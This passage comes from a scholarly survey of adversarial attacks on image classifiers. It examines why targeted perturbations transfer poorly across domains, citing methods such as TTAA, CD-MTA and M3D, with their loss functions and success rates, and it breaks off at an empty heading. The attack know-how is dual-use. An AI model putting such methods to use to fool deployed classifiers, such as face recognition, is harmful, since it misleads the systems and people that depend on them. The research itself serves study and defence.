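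Inkawhich and colleagues also used images perturbed by FDA or TMIM as starting points for a query-based attack, which estimates the target's own gradient from its responses. For mustelids through monkeys in Test 2, FDA alone reached 24% targeted success, and 1,000 queries raised this to 81%. TMIM alone reached 9%, and the same number of queries raised this to 55%. Starting from an unperturbed image, 1,000 queries gave 30%. An attack that rarely produces the chosen class may therefore still move the image much of the way towards it, but a restricted attacker cannot make the queries needed to finish.

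### Generators trained on photographs of the goal

Targeted attacks can also use a generator. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAA, which learns what the target class looks like from a large set of photographs of that class. A generator produces the perturbation, and a fixed classifier serves as the source model. During training, a small discriminator learns to distinguish the source model's intermediate representations of real target-class photographs from those of perturbed images.

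The generator minimises the sum of two losses. Let P(x) be the source model's predicted probabilities for a picture x, x′ the perturbed picture and e a photograph of the chosen class:

label loss = KL(P(x′) ‖ P(e)) + KL(P(e) ‖ P(x′))

feature loss = −log D(s_ℓ(x′))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Reducing the label loss therefore brings the source model's scores for the perturbed picture closer to its scores for a real example. D is the discriminator's estimate of how likely a representation is to have come from a real example, so the feature loss falls when the discriminator mistakes the perturbed picture's representation for a real example's. During training, Wang and colleagues also delete random squares from the perturbation, which keeps the generator from relying on one small part of the picture.

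The targeted attacks used a separate generator for each of three ImageNet classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), with a budget of 16. The in-domain test perturbed ImageNet photographs, the cross-domain test perturbed paintings, and both attacked ImageNet classifiers. Over the 18 pairs of different source and target models that appear in both tests, targeted success averages 76.2% in-domain and 57.4% cross-domain, so the cross-domain rate is 75% of the in-domain rate.

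The loss depends heavily on the source model. Average success falls from 76.0% to 42.5% with a VGG-19 source, but only from 70.7% to 61.5% with a DenseNet-121. TTP, an earlier targeted generator by Naseer and colleagues, succeeds less often than TTAA in both settings, but its rate drops less, from 55.0% to 49.1%, so TTAA's advantage shrinks when the pictures change.

These rates are much higher than those for proxy classes, but the attacker has far more data. The generator learned each class from 1,300 ImageNet photographs, about as many as ImageNet's training set contains for one class. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who "cannot access the data of the target domain", but their experiment does not match this description. They also say that the source models in the cross-domain test were trained on paintings, although their description of the set-up mentions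 only commonly used networks from a public software library. Even if the source models were trained on paintings, the attacker would still have the 1,300 photographs of each class.

The test pictures are also a problem. A painting usually has no correct class in ImageNet, so the target may have classified many of them with little confidence even before the attack. That could make them easier to push into the chosen class than photographs the target classifies well. The 57.4% targeted rate is good evidence that a generator can learn to make the target classify a painting as an owl, but it is little evidence of how well an attacker would do without the target's data.

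### An example image as the goal

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, removed the class from the attack altogether. Their generator attack, CD-MTA, takes two pictures, the one to perturb and an example of what the target should see. One trained generator can then aim at any class for which the attacker has a picture. Training lowers

10 · [1 − cos(s_ℓ(x′), s_ℓ(e))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(e))]

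where e is now the example picture, s_ℓ is the representation at one intermediate layer of the source model, and E is the part of the generator that reads the pictures. The first term reverses the approach of BIA, the untargeted generator described earlier, by pulling the perturbed picture's representation towards the example. The second term asks that the generator's own reader should also find the example in the perturbed picture. It cannot work alone, since without the first term the attack almost never succeeds, but it adds up to about ten points against some car classifiers.

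Comparing a picture with a single example usually works badly because the objects are in different places. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore keep the example's layout when they merge it with the other picture, so the generator can place each feature roughly where it appears in the example.

The generator was trained on 200 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16, then used to attack classifiers trained on seven other datasets, the same bird, car, aircraft and small-image datasets used for untargeted attacks. The source models were trained on ImageNet, and the generator saw none of the other datasets during training. Two earlier generators, CGNC and GAKer, were retrained on the same 200 classes for comparison. CGNC takes the name of the target class as text, while GAKer takes an image of the target but relies on features close to the source model's final output.

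The table averages the results over three source models, and for birds, cars and aircraft also over three targets. The third column is 100% divided by K, the number of classes. An attack scores this much if each picture gets the same answer whatever the goal, because one goal in K then matches that answer by chance.

| Target dataset | Classes | Same answer for every goal | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
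|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| SVHN | 10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

On birds, cars and aircraft, CD-MTA succeeds at 14 to 24 times the rate in the third column, so the example picture clearly steers the target. CGNC's rates stay close to that column on nearly every dataset, which suggests that the text naming the goal has almost no influence once the classes are new. A separate test on ImageNet supports this. Gonçalves and colleagues aimed all three generators at the 800 classes left out of training. Random noise and CD-MTA both sent about 20% of the misclassified pictures to the 200 training classes, which matches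 those classes' share of ImageNet. CGNC and GAKer sent about 30% there, so they were still pulling pictures towards the classes they had learned.

The results on the ten-class datasets are much weaker. CD-MTA barely exceeds 10% on CIFAR-10, and on STL-10 it reaches only 6.4%, which is lower than CGNC. That success rate is poor for an attacker, but it does not prove that CD-MTA fails to steer errors toward the target class. These classifiers resist perturbation well, and if the attack caused errors on only 15% of pictures, over two fifths of those errors would be in the target class. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the attack caused few errors or targeted them poorly.

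Even the better cross-domain results are a small fraction of CD-MTA's in-domain success rate. With a DenseNet-121 source, CD-MTA steers an ImageNet ResNet-50 to the chosen class 44.1% of the time. Against the ResNet-50 classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, it succeeds 13.8% of the time on average, or 31% of the in-domain rate. With a VGG-19 source, the in-domain rate is 30.0% and the cross-domain average is 5.8%, or 19% of the in-domain rate. The cross-domain classifiers have fewer classes, so an attack is slightly more likely to hit the chosen class by chance, and the real loss is a little larger.

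Untargeted attacks lose much less of their effect on these datasets than targeted attacks, which lose most of theirs. BIA's effect on the same nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers was about 79% of its effect on ImageNet targets, although it used a smaller budget of 10. The generators and source models differ, so this is not a matched comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks, but the difference is large and agrees with the Places365 results.

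CD-MTA meets the conditions of a restricted attack better than the 2021 method or TTAA because it needs no queries to the target and none of its training data. It does need an example image of the goal class, which Gonçalves and colleagues argue a real attacker would have. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for another person, for instance, knows who that person is and can find a photograph. In the experiments, though, the examples came from each dataset's own evaluation set, so they share the style, framing and resolution of the target's training pictures. A photograph from elsewhere might work less well.

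*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It studies a related attack on models that match pictures with text, using sets of proxy examples as the goal. When the proxies came from Caltech-256 instead of ImageNet, success mostly dropped, even though the 16 test classes were the same. Averaging over several proxies reduced the drop, and an attacker with more than one photograph of the goal could probably do something similar with CD-MTA.

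Hardening the target model also limits targeted attacks. CD-MTA's targeted success was at most 0.56% against an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Wang and colleagues report that TTAA lost only about four points against adversarially trained targets in their paintings test, but they do not say how strongly those models were hardened. Differences between the attacks do not convincingly explain such a large gap between the two results, and neither paper tests hardened models from a foreign domain.

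### The charge that earlier attacks used the target's data

Gonçalves and colleagues accuse five earlier papers of "data leakage". In their account, these papers call an attack cross-domain because the generator trains on images from another domain, such as paintings, but the classifier that supplies the loss was trained on the target's own dataset. They say that TTP and CGNC also use images from that dataset to learn what the intended class looks like. The five papers include TTAA and CDA, the untargeted generator by Naseer and colleagues described in the previous section.

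TTAA's description of its experiments supports the criticism from Gonçalves and colleagues, since it used 1,300 photographs of each target class. Their criticism of CDA is right about the attacks from ImageNet source models but not about those from the chest X-ray model. CDA's untargeted attack also needs no true labels, although Gonçalves and colleagues say that CDA computes its loss from them. The researchers they criticise do not appear to have published a reply.

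Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "cross-domain". If the term describes only the pictures that train the generator, the earlier papers used it correctly. That usage is still common. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* describes CDA as an attack from a source domain of paintings or cartoons to a target domain of ImageNet. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also uses "cross-domain" for a test of targeted attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. The test perturbs chest X-rays and overhead photographs instead of the original pictures, but keeps the same goals. Such tests are useful, but they cannot support a claim about attackers who lack the target's training data. Wang and colleagues made that claim for TTAA.

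The 2021 experiments on disjoint classes avoid this problem because no source model saw the target's classes or training photographs. Gonçalves and colleagues do not cite them, and their claim that only untargeted attacks had crossed domains before is too broad. However, CD-MTA appears to be the first of these attacks to reach new classes without querying the target or using training photographs from its dataset. The rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because Inkawhich and colleagues averaged over pairs they had picked as promising, while Gonçalves and colleagues averaged over every class in each dataset.

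### When the attacker knows the features

A targeted attack might fail on foreign classes because a class is missing or because the source model's features differ too much from the target model's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these reasons by removing the second. It attacks classifiers built on public encoders, networks that turn a picture into a general-purpose representation. The attacker has the exact encoder the target uses but does not know which classes the finished classifier distinguishes.

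As in CD-MTA, the target is an image, which Lei and colleagues call the threat image. A generator learns to perturb every image so that the encoder E gives it nearly the same representation as the threat image e. The unknown classifier F sits on top of the encoder. If an image x with perturbation δ satisfies E(x + δ) = E(e), then F(E(x + δ)) = F(E(e)), whatever classes F has. The attacker therefore does not need to know the name of the target class or even the list of classes.

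Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the generator on one of three ten-class datasets and the classifier on the same one or another, which gave nine combinations. Average targeted success ranged from 60.8% to 100% and exceeded 90% in seven of the nine. It was lowest when the generator learned from CIFAR-10 and the classifier sorted animal images from another dataset. Success in that combination varied from 21.2% to 98.3% depending on the encoder, so a change of dataset can still weaken the attack considerably even when the attacker knows the encoder.

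This attacker is far from restricted because they have most of the target model, and with ten classes, an attack that always produced the same class would succeed 10% of the time. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker who knows the target's features exactly can usually make it predict a class they didn't know existed. The missing class therefore cannot be the main reason CD-MTA's success rate drops to around 12% on birds, cars and aircraft. The more likely reason is that the two models have learned different features.

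## What causes the loss

Attacks may lose success across domains because the source and target models learned different features. Three other explanations appear in the literature. The target's images may differ from the source's in basic statistics such as brightness, contrast and resolution. The attack may fit the perturbation too closely to the boundaries between the source model's classes. The source model's task may be too coarse for that model to learn the details that the target relies on.

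These explanations are compatible, and some overlap, since a coarse task is one reason two models might learn different features. To explain the loss across domains, a cause must reduce success more when the domain changes than when it stays the same. An attack that fits its source too closely, for example, transfers poorly even between two ImageNet models. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change the supposed cause and keep everything else fixed. Much of the published evidence is only correlational, and most of it comes from within one domain.

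### Predictive but fragile features

The best-known account of why attacks transfer at all comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

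average of y · φ(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of [ lowest value of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training reinforces every useful feature, robust or not. If a faint texture identifies dogs as reliably as ears do, the network will learn both. An attacker can then reverse the texture without visibly changing the ears.

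To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took training images, perturbed each one until an ordinary network assigned it to another class t, and relabelled it as t. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on unperturbed, correctly labelled photographs. They picked t at random in one version and based it on the true class in the other. In the second version, every dog might be relabelled as a cat, so a network that learned only the features a person can see would misclassify the test photographs.

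| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A second network that learns "cat" from perturbed images of dogs can recognise many real cats, so the perturbation must contain a learnable pattern that real cats also have. In a targeted attack, the perturbation therefore carries information about the chosen class and does not merely damage the picture.

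*Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment by Gabriel Goh, points out that the perturbations might also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, which could account for some of the accuracy in the random version. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the fixed version rules this out, because its robust features point to the wrong class. The reply is convincing, so the last row of the table is the one to rely on. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer, and a network trained on them does not classify well. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their account of transfer, since perturbations without the shared patterns neither transfer nor train a network to classify well.

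The direct evidence on transfer in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a correlation. Five architectures were trained on the relabelled images from a ResNet-50, and those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five is a small sample, and the architectures differ in many other ways.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragile features belong to the data distribution, so networks trained on separate samples from the same distribution will find similar ones. If the distribution changes, the networks may find different features. The theory behind the shared-patterns view therefore also predicts some loss across domains. The size of the loss depends on how many of one domain's fragile features are also predictive in the other.

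Fragile features may be less widely shared than this suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares ordinary supervised networks with networks that learned by contrastive training, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, or by removing noise. Features useful to the supervised networks were of little use to the others, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between the groups. Two models trained on the same images can therefore have different fragile features if their training objectives differ. This fits the CDTA experiments, where the standard contrastive source model did poorly. The modified version did well, however, so the features are not completely separate.

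### Making two models learn different things

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested the feature explanation by intervention. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both models were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

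Tramèr and colleagues then changed two central pixels in every image. In 3s, one pixel became positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. The sign of the two pixels' product therefore identified the class perfectly, but neither pixel alone gave any information about it. The linear model could not use this clue, but the quadratic model relied on it. Both models remained easy to attack, but an attack on one no longer fooled the other. Fooling both required adding the two perturbations together.

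This experiment shows that a difference in features can stop transfer completely, even between accurate and fragile models trained on the same images. Because the clue was artificial, the experiment does not show how often this happens, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has the same property.

On unaltered digits, the models tested shared many of their vulnerabilities, but not all. For one pair of fully connected networks, an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions fooled the source, and 25 of those also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. An untargeted attacker needs only one shared direction, but a targeted attacker has fewer to choose from because the direction must also lead to the right class.

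Some of the shared directions come from the data itself. Without using a model, Tramèr and colleagues shifted each digit in the direction from its own class's average to the other class's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for the linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for the quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Models that learn from the same classes share this weakness because they all have to respond to the same difference between averages. A restricted attacker does not have the target's images, and the class averages in another domain may differ in a different direction.

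Changing which features the source model learns also changes how well its adversarial examples transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) used adversarial training to make source models rely more on robust features. Adversarial examples made on these models fooled ordinary classifiers more often than those made on an ordinary source model, which suggests that classifiers share robust features more widely than fragile ones. The benefit shrank when the adversarial training was too strong.

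*Defense That Attacks* (2025) links the same advantage to the parts of a picture that each model uses. Hardened models respond to whole objects, while ordinary models tend to respond to small patches, and perturbations from ordinary models transfer mostly between closely related networks, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. The hardening was an experimental intervention, but the paper shows only a correlation between the advantage and the parts of the picture used. Both works test transfer between architectures, so they support the feature explanation in general but don't measure how much of the loss between domains it explains.

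### Why a targeted attack asks for more

Let F_k be the score that the target model gives class k after the attack. The two goals then become:

untargeted: F_k > F_y for at least one class k ≠ y

targeted: F_t > F_k for every class k ≠ t

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any one of the 999 wrong classes outscores the true class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if its chosen class, t, outscores all 999 others. These counts exaggerate the difference, because most classes never score high enough to compete with t. But a targeted attack does need the source and target models to distinguish t in similar ways from its closest competitors, as well as from the true class.

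A picture with two pixels and three classes is enough to show the effect. Suppose every model gives the clean picture, a dog, a score of 1.5 for dog and 0 for cat and boat. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 1, and wants the answer "cat". To keep the arithmetic simple, the dog score stays at 1.5, while the other scores depend on the changes δ₁ and δ₂:

| Model | Cat score | Boat score |
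|---|---|---|
| Source | 2δ₁ + δ₂ | 2δ₁ − δ₂ |
| In-domain target | 1.8δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ | 1.9δ₁ − 0.7δ₂ |
| Cross-domain target | 1.6δ₁ − 0.4δ₂ | 1.5δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ |

On the source model, raising δ₁ makes the picture less like a dog, and raising δ₂ makes it more like a cat than a boat. The best targeted attack is therefore δ = (1, 1), which gives these scores:

| Model | Dog | Cat | Boat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
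| Source | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Cat |
| In-domain target | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 | Cat |
| Cross-domain target | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Boat |

The attack makes both targets misclassify the image, but only the in-domain target outputs the chosen class. The directions in which the cat score rises fastest relative to the dog score are fairly similar for the source and the cross-domain target. They are (2, 1) and (1.6, −0.4), about 41 degrees apart. Relative to the boat score, the directions are (0, 2) and (0.1, −1), which are nearly opposite, at about 174 degrees apart.

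A larger budget does not help. With δ = (2, 2), the cross-domain target scores cat at 2.4 and boat at 4.2, so the error is more certain but still not the one the attacker wants. An attacker who knew the target model could easily produce "cat" with δ = (1, −1), which would give cat 2.0 and boat 0.9, but an attacker using this source model moves the second pixel the wrong way.

The distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured on handwritten digits show why overshooting works so well for untargeted attacks. Along the attack direction, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the clean image, and another model's boundary was only about 0.32 further or nearer. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both. For a target model hardened by adversarial training, the gap between the two boundaries was still only 0.63.

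With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because any error gives the attacker's class. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates transfer with two linear models that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Two-class examples like this make transfer look simpler than it is for a targeted attack on a classifier with many classes.

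The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that in early experiments on ImageNet, untargeted examples transferred much better than targeted ones, even though the models' decision boundaries aligned well. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. Feature-space attacks have since produced targeted examples that do transfer between architectures within ImageNet, so weak attacks were part of the reason for the early failures.

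### Attacks that disturb only the source's last layers

Inkawhich and colleagues examined how far an attack's effect reaches inside each network. They used the helper networks from FDA, which estimate from the representation at one layer how likely a picture is to belong to class t. The disruption at layer ℓ is the change in that estimate:

disruption at ℓ = p(t | s_ℓ(x + δ)) − p(t | s_ℓ(x))

The same formula applies to the target model, with helper networks trained on the target's own layers. Inkawhich and colleagues computed it on 5,000 adversarial examples per attack, transferred in both directions between a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. Both networks were trained on all of ImageNet.

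TMIM, the output-layer attack, strongly disrupted only the last few layers of the source network. It hardly affected the source's earlier layers or any layer of the target network. The single-layer version of FDA made the middle layers of both networks respond as if to the chosen class t, though more strongly in the source. Its effect then fell sharply in the last layers, so an image could resemble class t halfway through the network and still be classified as something else. Attacking more layers spread the disruption, and adding the cross-entropy term restored it near the output.

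Disruption measures movement towards the chosen class t, so a low value does not mean that the target model classified the image correctly. TMIM's perturbations made the DenseNet-121 misclassify almost half of the images, but rarely as class t.

The method itself produces part of the contrast, because FDA directly maximises the helper networks' estimates in the source. The results for the target are more informative, since the attack did not use the target's helper networks. Changing only the attack's objective is also a direct test of whether the objective affects success. The explanation of why the change helps is weaker, because it rests on a correlation between disruption and success across a few attacks.

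In another experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise instead of a picture and optimised it for a chosen class over 200 steps, with no limit on the size of the changes. The DenseNet-121 assigned the chosen class to 10.1% of the images from an output-layer attack and 65.8% of those from the four-layer FDA with cross-entropy. Noise contains no original object to suppress, so the difference comes from how closely the two models match in what they classify as the chosen class. The output-layer attack mostly found patterns that only its source model put in that class.

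Neither experiment changed the domain. The evidence about domains comes from the tests on separate ImageNet subsets, where TMIM lost a larger share of its targeted success than FDA did. Overfitting to the source's boundaries therefore explains some of the loss between domains, and much of the general weakness of output-layer attacks. Mismatched boundaries may also have made the cross-entropy term harmful against a 15-class target, but this remains untested.

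More recent results support the advantage of intermediate layers but clarify what the models share. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* finds that in targeted transfer, attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat attacks on the final scores. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes a different kind of attack, which directly changes the numbers inside the network instead of the pixels. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the source, while internal perturbations mostly failed to transfer. They occasionally succeeded in part at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much.

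The two findings are consistent, because FDA uses internal layers to set its objective but still changes pixels. Two networks can respond to the same texture in a photograph while representing it in entirely different ways. A pattern in the image carries over between networks, and attacking intermediate layers finds such patterns better than attacking final scores.

### A bound and the assumption behind it

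Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, derive a formal limit on how badly a targeted attack can transfer. Let m(h) be the share of perturbed images that a classifier h does not assign to class t, and d(h, h′) the share on which two classifiers disagree. If the target f misses class t on some image, then either the source s misses it too, or s gives class t and the two models disagree. Therefore

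m(f) ≤ m(s) + d(s, f)

The attacker cannot measure d(s, f) because they cannot see f. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in a set H that contains both models:

m(f) ≤ m(s) + max over h, h′ in H of d(h, h′) + Ω

The small term Ω accounts for the error in estimating the other two terms from a limited number of images. If the attack fails on 2% of images in the source, and no two models in H disagree on more than 30%, it fails on at most about 32% in the target.

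The derivation assumes that H contains every classifier that performs well on one task, and that both s and f belong to it. This is reasonable for two ImageNet models. A classifier of bird species does not perform well on ImageNet's task, so it lies outside H, and the largest disagreement within H no longer limits how much it can disagree with the source. If the two models have different class lists, d(s, f) is undefined until someone decides which classes correspond. Enlarging H to cover both domains makes the bound valid again, but the largest disagreement may then approach 100%, and the bound would permit any result.

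The bound may be too loose even within ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues' attack, M3D, reached the chosen class on 98.3% of images in an ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 0.85% in a ResNet-50 hardened against small changes to every pixel. If the hardened model counts as performing well, the largest disagreement in H is at least 97%, and the bound allows an attack to miss on about 99% of images in any target. M3D missed on only 6% to 8% of images in four other ordinary networks, so the bound holds in this case but does not predict the outcome.

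It is more useful as a guide to designing attacks. M3D trains a generator against two source models at once. The source models learn to classify clean photographs correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on the perturbed ones, and the generator learns to make both of them give class t. This pushes the generator towards patterns that different models read in the same way. Zhao and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler versions, always with ResNet-50 source models and a budget of 16:

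| Version | Four ordinary ImageNet targets, targeted success | Target trained on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed source model | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| Two trainable source models | 80.4% | 31.5% |
| Two trained to disagree (M3D) | 93.6% | 65.4% |

The last column is close to a cross-domain test. Its target, also a ResNet-50, learned ImageNet's classes from photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made ordinary textures an unreliable clue. Reducing disagreement more than doubled success on this target and raised it by about a sixth on the ordinary targets. Some of that difference arises because success on the ordinary targets had less room to rise, but the gain on the stylised target is large even without the comparison.

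Another comparison changes only the target's training images. Both targets are ResNet-50 networks with the same classes, but one was trained only on stylised pictures and the other on both stylised pictures and ordinary photographs.

| Attack | Stylised and ordinary pictures | Stylised pictures only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA, adapted to targeted attacks | 75.9% | 9.2% | 12% |
| TTP | 87.4% | 30.2% | 35% |
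| M3D | 95.6% | 65.4% | 68% |

A target trained on stylised pictures, without ordinary textures, resists patterns from a source that learned from those textures. Adding ordinary photographs to the target's training removes most of that resistance. This is some of the best evidence that the loss occurs because the source and target learn different features. Stylised pictures also differ from photographs in colour and contrast, so the comparison does not fully rule out input statistics as a cause. The choice of objective matters too, because attacks differ greatly in success against the same pair of targets.

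Zhao and colleagues found that M3D and TTP cause errors at similar rates, but M3D produces the attacker's chosen class far more often. We would expect this from the two-pixel example if training the source models to disagree removes directions on which other models would also disagree.

M3D also outperformed TTP on Google's vision service, whose training data are unknown. Averaged over five classes, the chosen class appeared among the returned labels for 38% of M3D's images and 12% of TTP's. The difference between the attacks is more reliable than either percentage. The percentages are hard to interpret because a match with any of about ten labels counted, "dog" was accepted for bulldog, and the comparison has no noise baseline.

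### Textures that need no source model

If fitting to the source were the only cause of the loss, a pattern made without any source model would not lose success across domains. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) tested two such patterns from computer graphics. Perlin noise blends random gradients across a grid, and a further step turns the result into winding bands. Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches. Four numbers control how each pattern looks.

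Co and colleagues generated 1,000 patterns of each kind and added every pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16. They counted all wrong answers, including those the network would have given without the pattern. The table shows their results for Inception v3, which misclassifies 22.3% of the clean photographs. To correct for these errors, the last column gives the share of correct answers lost to the median pattern, assuming no pattern corrected a wrong answer.

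| Perturbation | Median pattern, wrong answers | Strongest pattern, wrong answers | Correct answers lost, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 27.0% | 27.9% | 6% |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 61.8% | 34% |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 73.2% | 46% |

A typical Perlin pattern, made without any knowledge of the network or the photograph, makes the network misclassify almost half of the photographs it would otherwise get right. Random pixel noise of the same size causes few such errors, so the pattern's structure matters as well as its size. One strong Perlin pattern was tested on five networks, and the share of correct answers lost ranged from 32% for an adversarially trained network to 81% for VGG-19. Patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80.

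The paper also reports success rates as high as 98.3%, but these count an attack on an image as successful if any of 1,000 patterns fools the classifier. The median is therefore a better guide to a restricted attacker's chances.

These patterns rarely determine which wrong class an image receives. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single class received more than 10% of the images. There were exceptions. With one Gabor pattern, 37.8% of the misclassified images were labelled "window screen", and some Perlin patterns often produced "brain coral". Both classes resemble the noise itself. In general, though, the texture acts like δ₁ in the two-pixel example and moves the image out of its class without moving it toward any particular other class.

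Networks with quite different architectures share a sensitivity to texture. An untargeted attack can exploit this without matching the source model's features to the target's, which helps explain why untargeted attacks lose less success across domains. Some cross-domain success may therefore have nothing to do with the source model, and random pixel noise is too weak a baseline for generators that produce large repeating textures. Procedural noise with the same perturbation budget would be fairer, but the standard bird, car and aircraft tests don't include it.

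All five networks were trained on ImageNet, however, and Co and colleagues think this is one reason the patterns transfer so consistently. They also found that the noise hides objects from YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in pictures, so the weakness extends beyond classification. That result does not show how the noise would affect a classifier trained from scratch on X-rays or satellite images.

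### Image statistics and coarse labels

Differences in basic image statistics have the least direct support. When a classifier normalises its input with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the mean cancels out of the effect of a perturbation:

(x + δ − μ) ÷ σ − (x − μ) ÷ σ = δ ÷ σ

A different σ rescales the perturbation that reaches the network but hardly changes its direction. Rescaling alone could weaken an attack, but it would seldom replace one wrong class with another. Resolution could matter more, because a texture that suits large photographs may not fit an image 32 pixels across.

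Random normalisation comes closest to an intervention. It varied brightness and contrast while the generator was training, and it strengthened BIA by about the same factor on ImageNet as on foreign targets. If differences in brightness and contrast were a major cause of the loss between domains, random normalisation should have helped clearly more on the foreign targets. Giving more weight to the main object narrowed the gap slightly, which fits the feature explanation better. A direct test would retrain the target on the same photographs after changing only their brightness, contrast or resolution.

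The coarse-task explanation also rests mainly on correlation, because the ImageNet subset with 20 broad classes differed from the smaller subsets in more than its number of classes. Coarseness cannot be the whole explanation, since the source with all 1,000 classes transferred poorly to 15-class targets. Models may rely on different features when the source's classes are either coarser or finer than the target's. Researchers could separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures by training several source models on the same photographs, sorted into 15, 100 or 1,000 classes, and attacking the same target from each.

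## Whether public pretraining removes the difference between domains

Owners of specialised classifiers often start from a public network that has already learned general visual features, typically from ImageNet (pretraining), and train it further on their own pictures of moths, retinas or machine parts (fine-tuning). An attacker can download the same public network. On the barrier view, the target is still foreign because its classes and fine-tuning images are private. On the shared-patterns view, the source and target share too much training for that to matter. Attackers can also use source models trained on captioned pictures from across the web, which may cover nearly all kinds of photograph.

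Researchers label this setting differently. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, treat it as a special case of cross-domain transfer. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call it "grey-box". Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, count an attack built on the target's parent network as white-box. An attacker who knows the parent is not fully restricted, because the target either keeps the parent's weights or was trained starting from them. But this attacker needs no queries or private images, and may be able to guess the parent.

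### Why fine-tuning leaves old weaknesses in place

Let g(x) be the public network's representation of a picture at some layer, and g′(x) the representation at the same layer after fine-tuning. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the owner keeps the public network fixed and trains only a new final layer with weights W. Then g′ = g, and a perturbation δ changes the target's class scores by

W · [ g(x + δ) − g(x) ]

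The attacker does not know W but can compute everything inside the brackets. A large change there will alter the scores unless W happens to be insensitive to it.

Other methods keep the public weights and add small trainable parts. LoRA replaces a weight matrix M with M + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few values, and AdaptFormer attaches small modules. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it starts from the public values. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which are useful for most kinds of picture, so further training is unlikely to change these layers much.

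If full fine-tuning moves the representations of the clean and perturbed pictures by at most r each, the triangle inequality gives

‖g′(x + δ) − g′(x)‖ ≥ ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ − 2r

For example, if the attack moves a representation by 10 in the public network and r is 2, the same perturbation moves it by at least 6 in the target. An attack can therefore survive fine-tuning, but it might still fail because later layers could recover the right class.

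### Attacks on a public model's descendants

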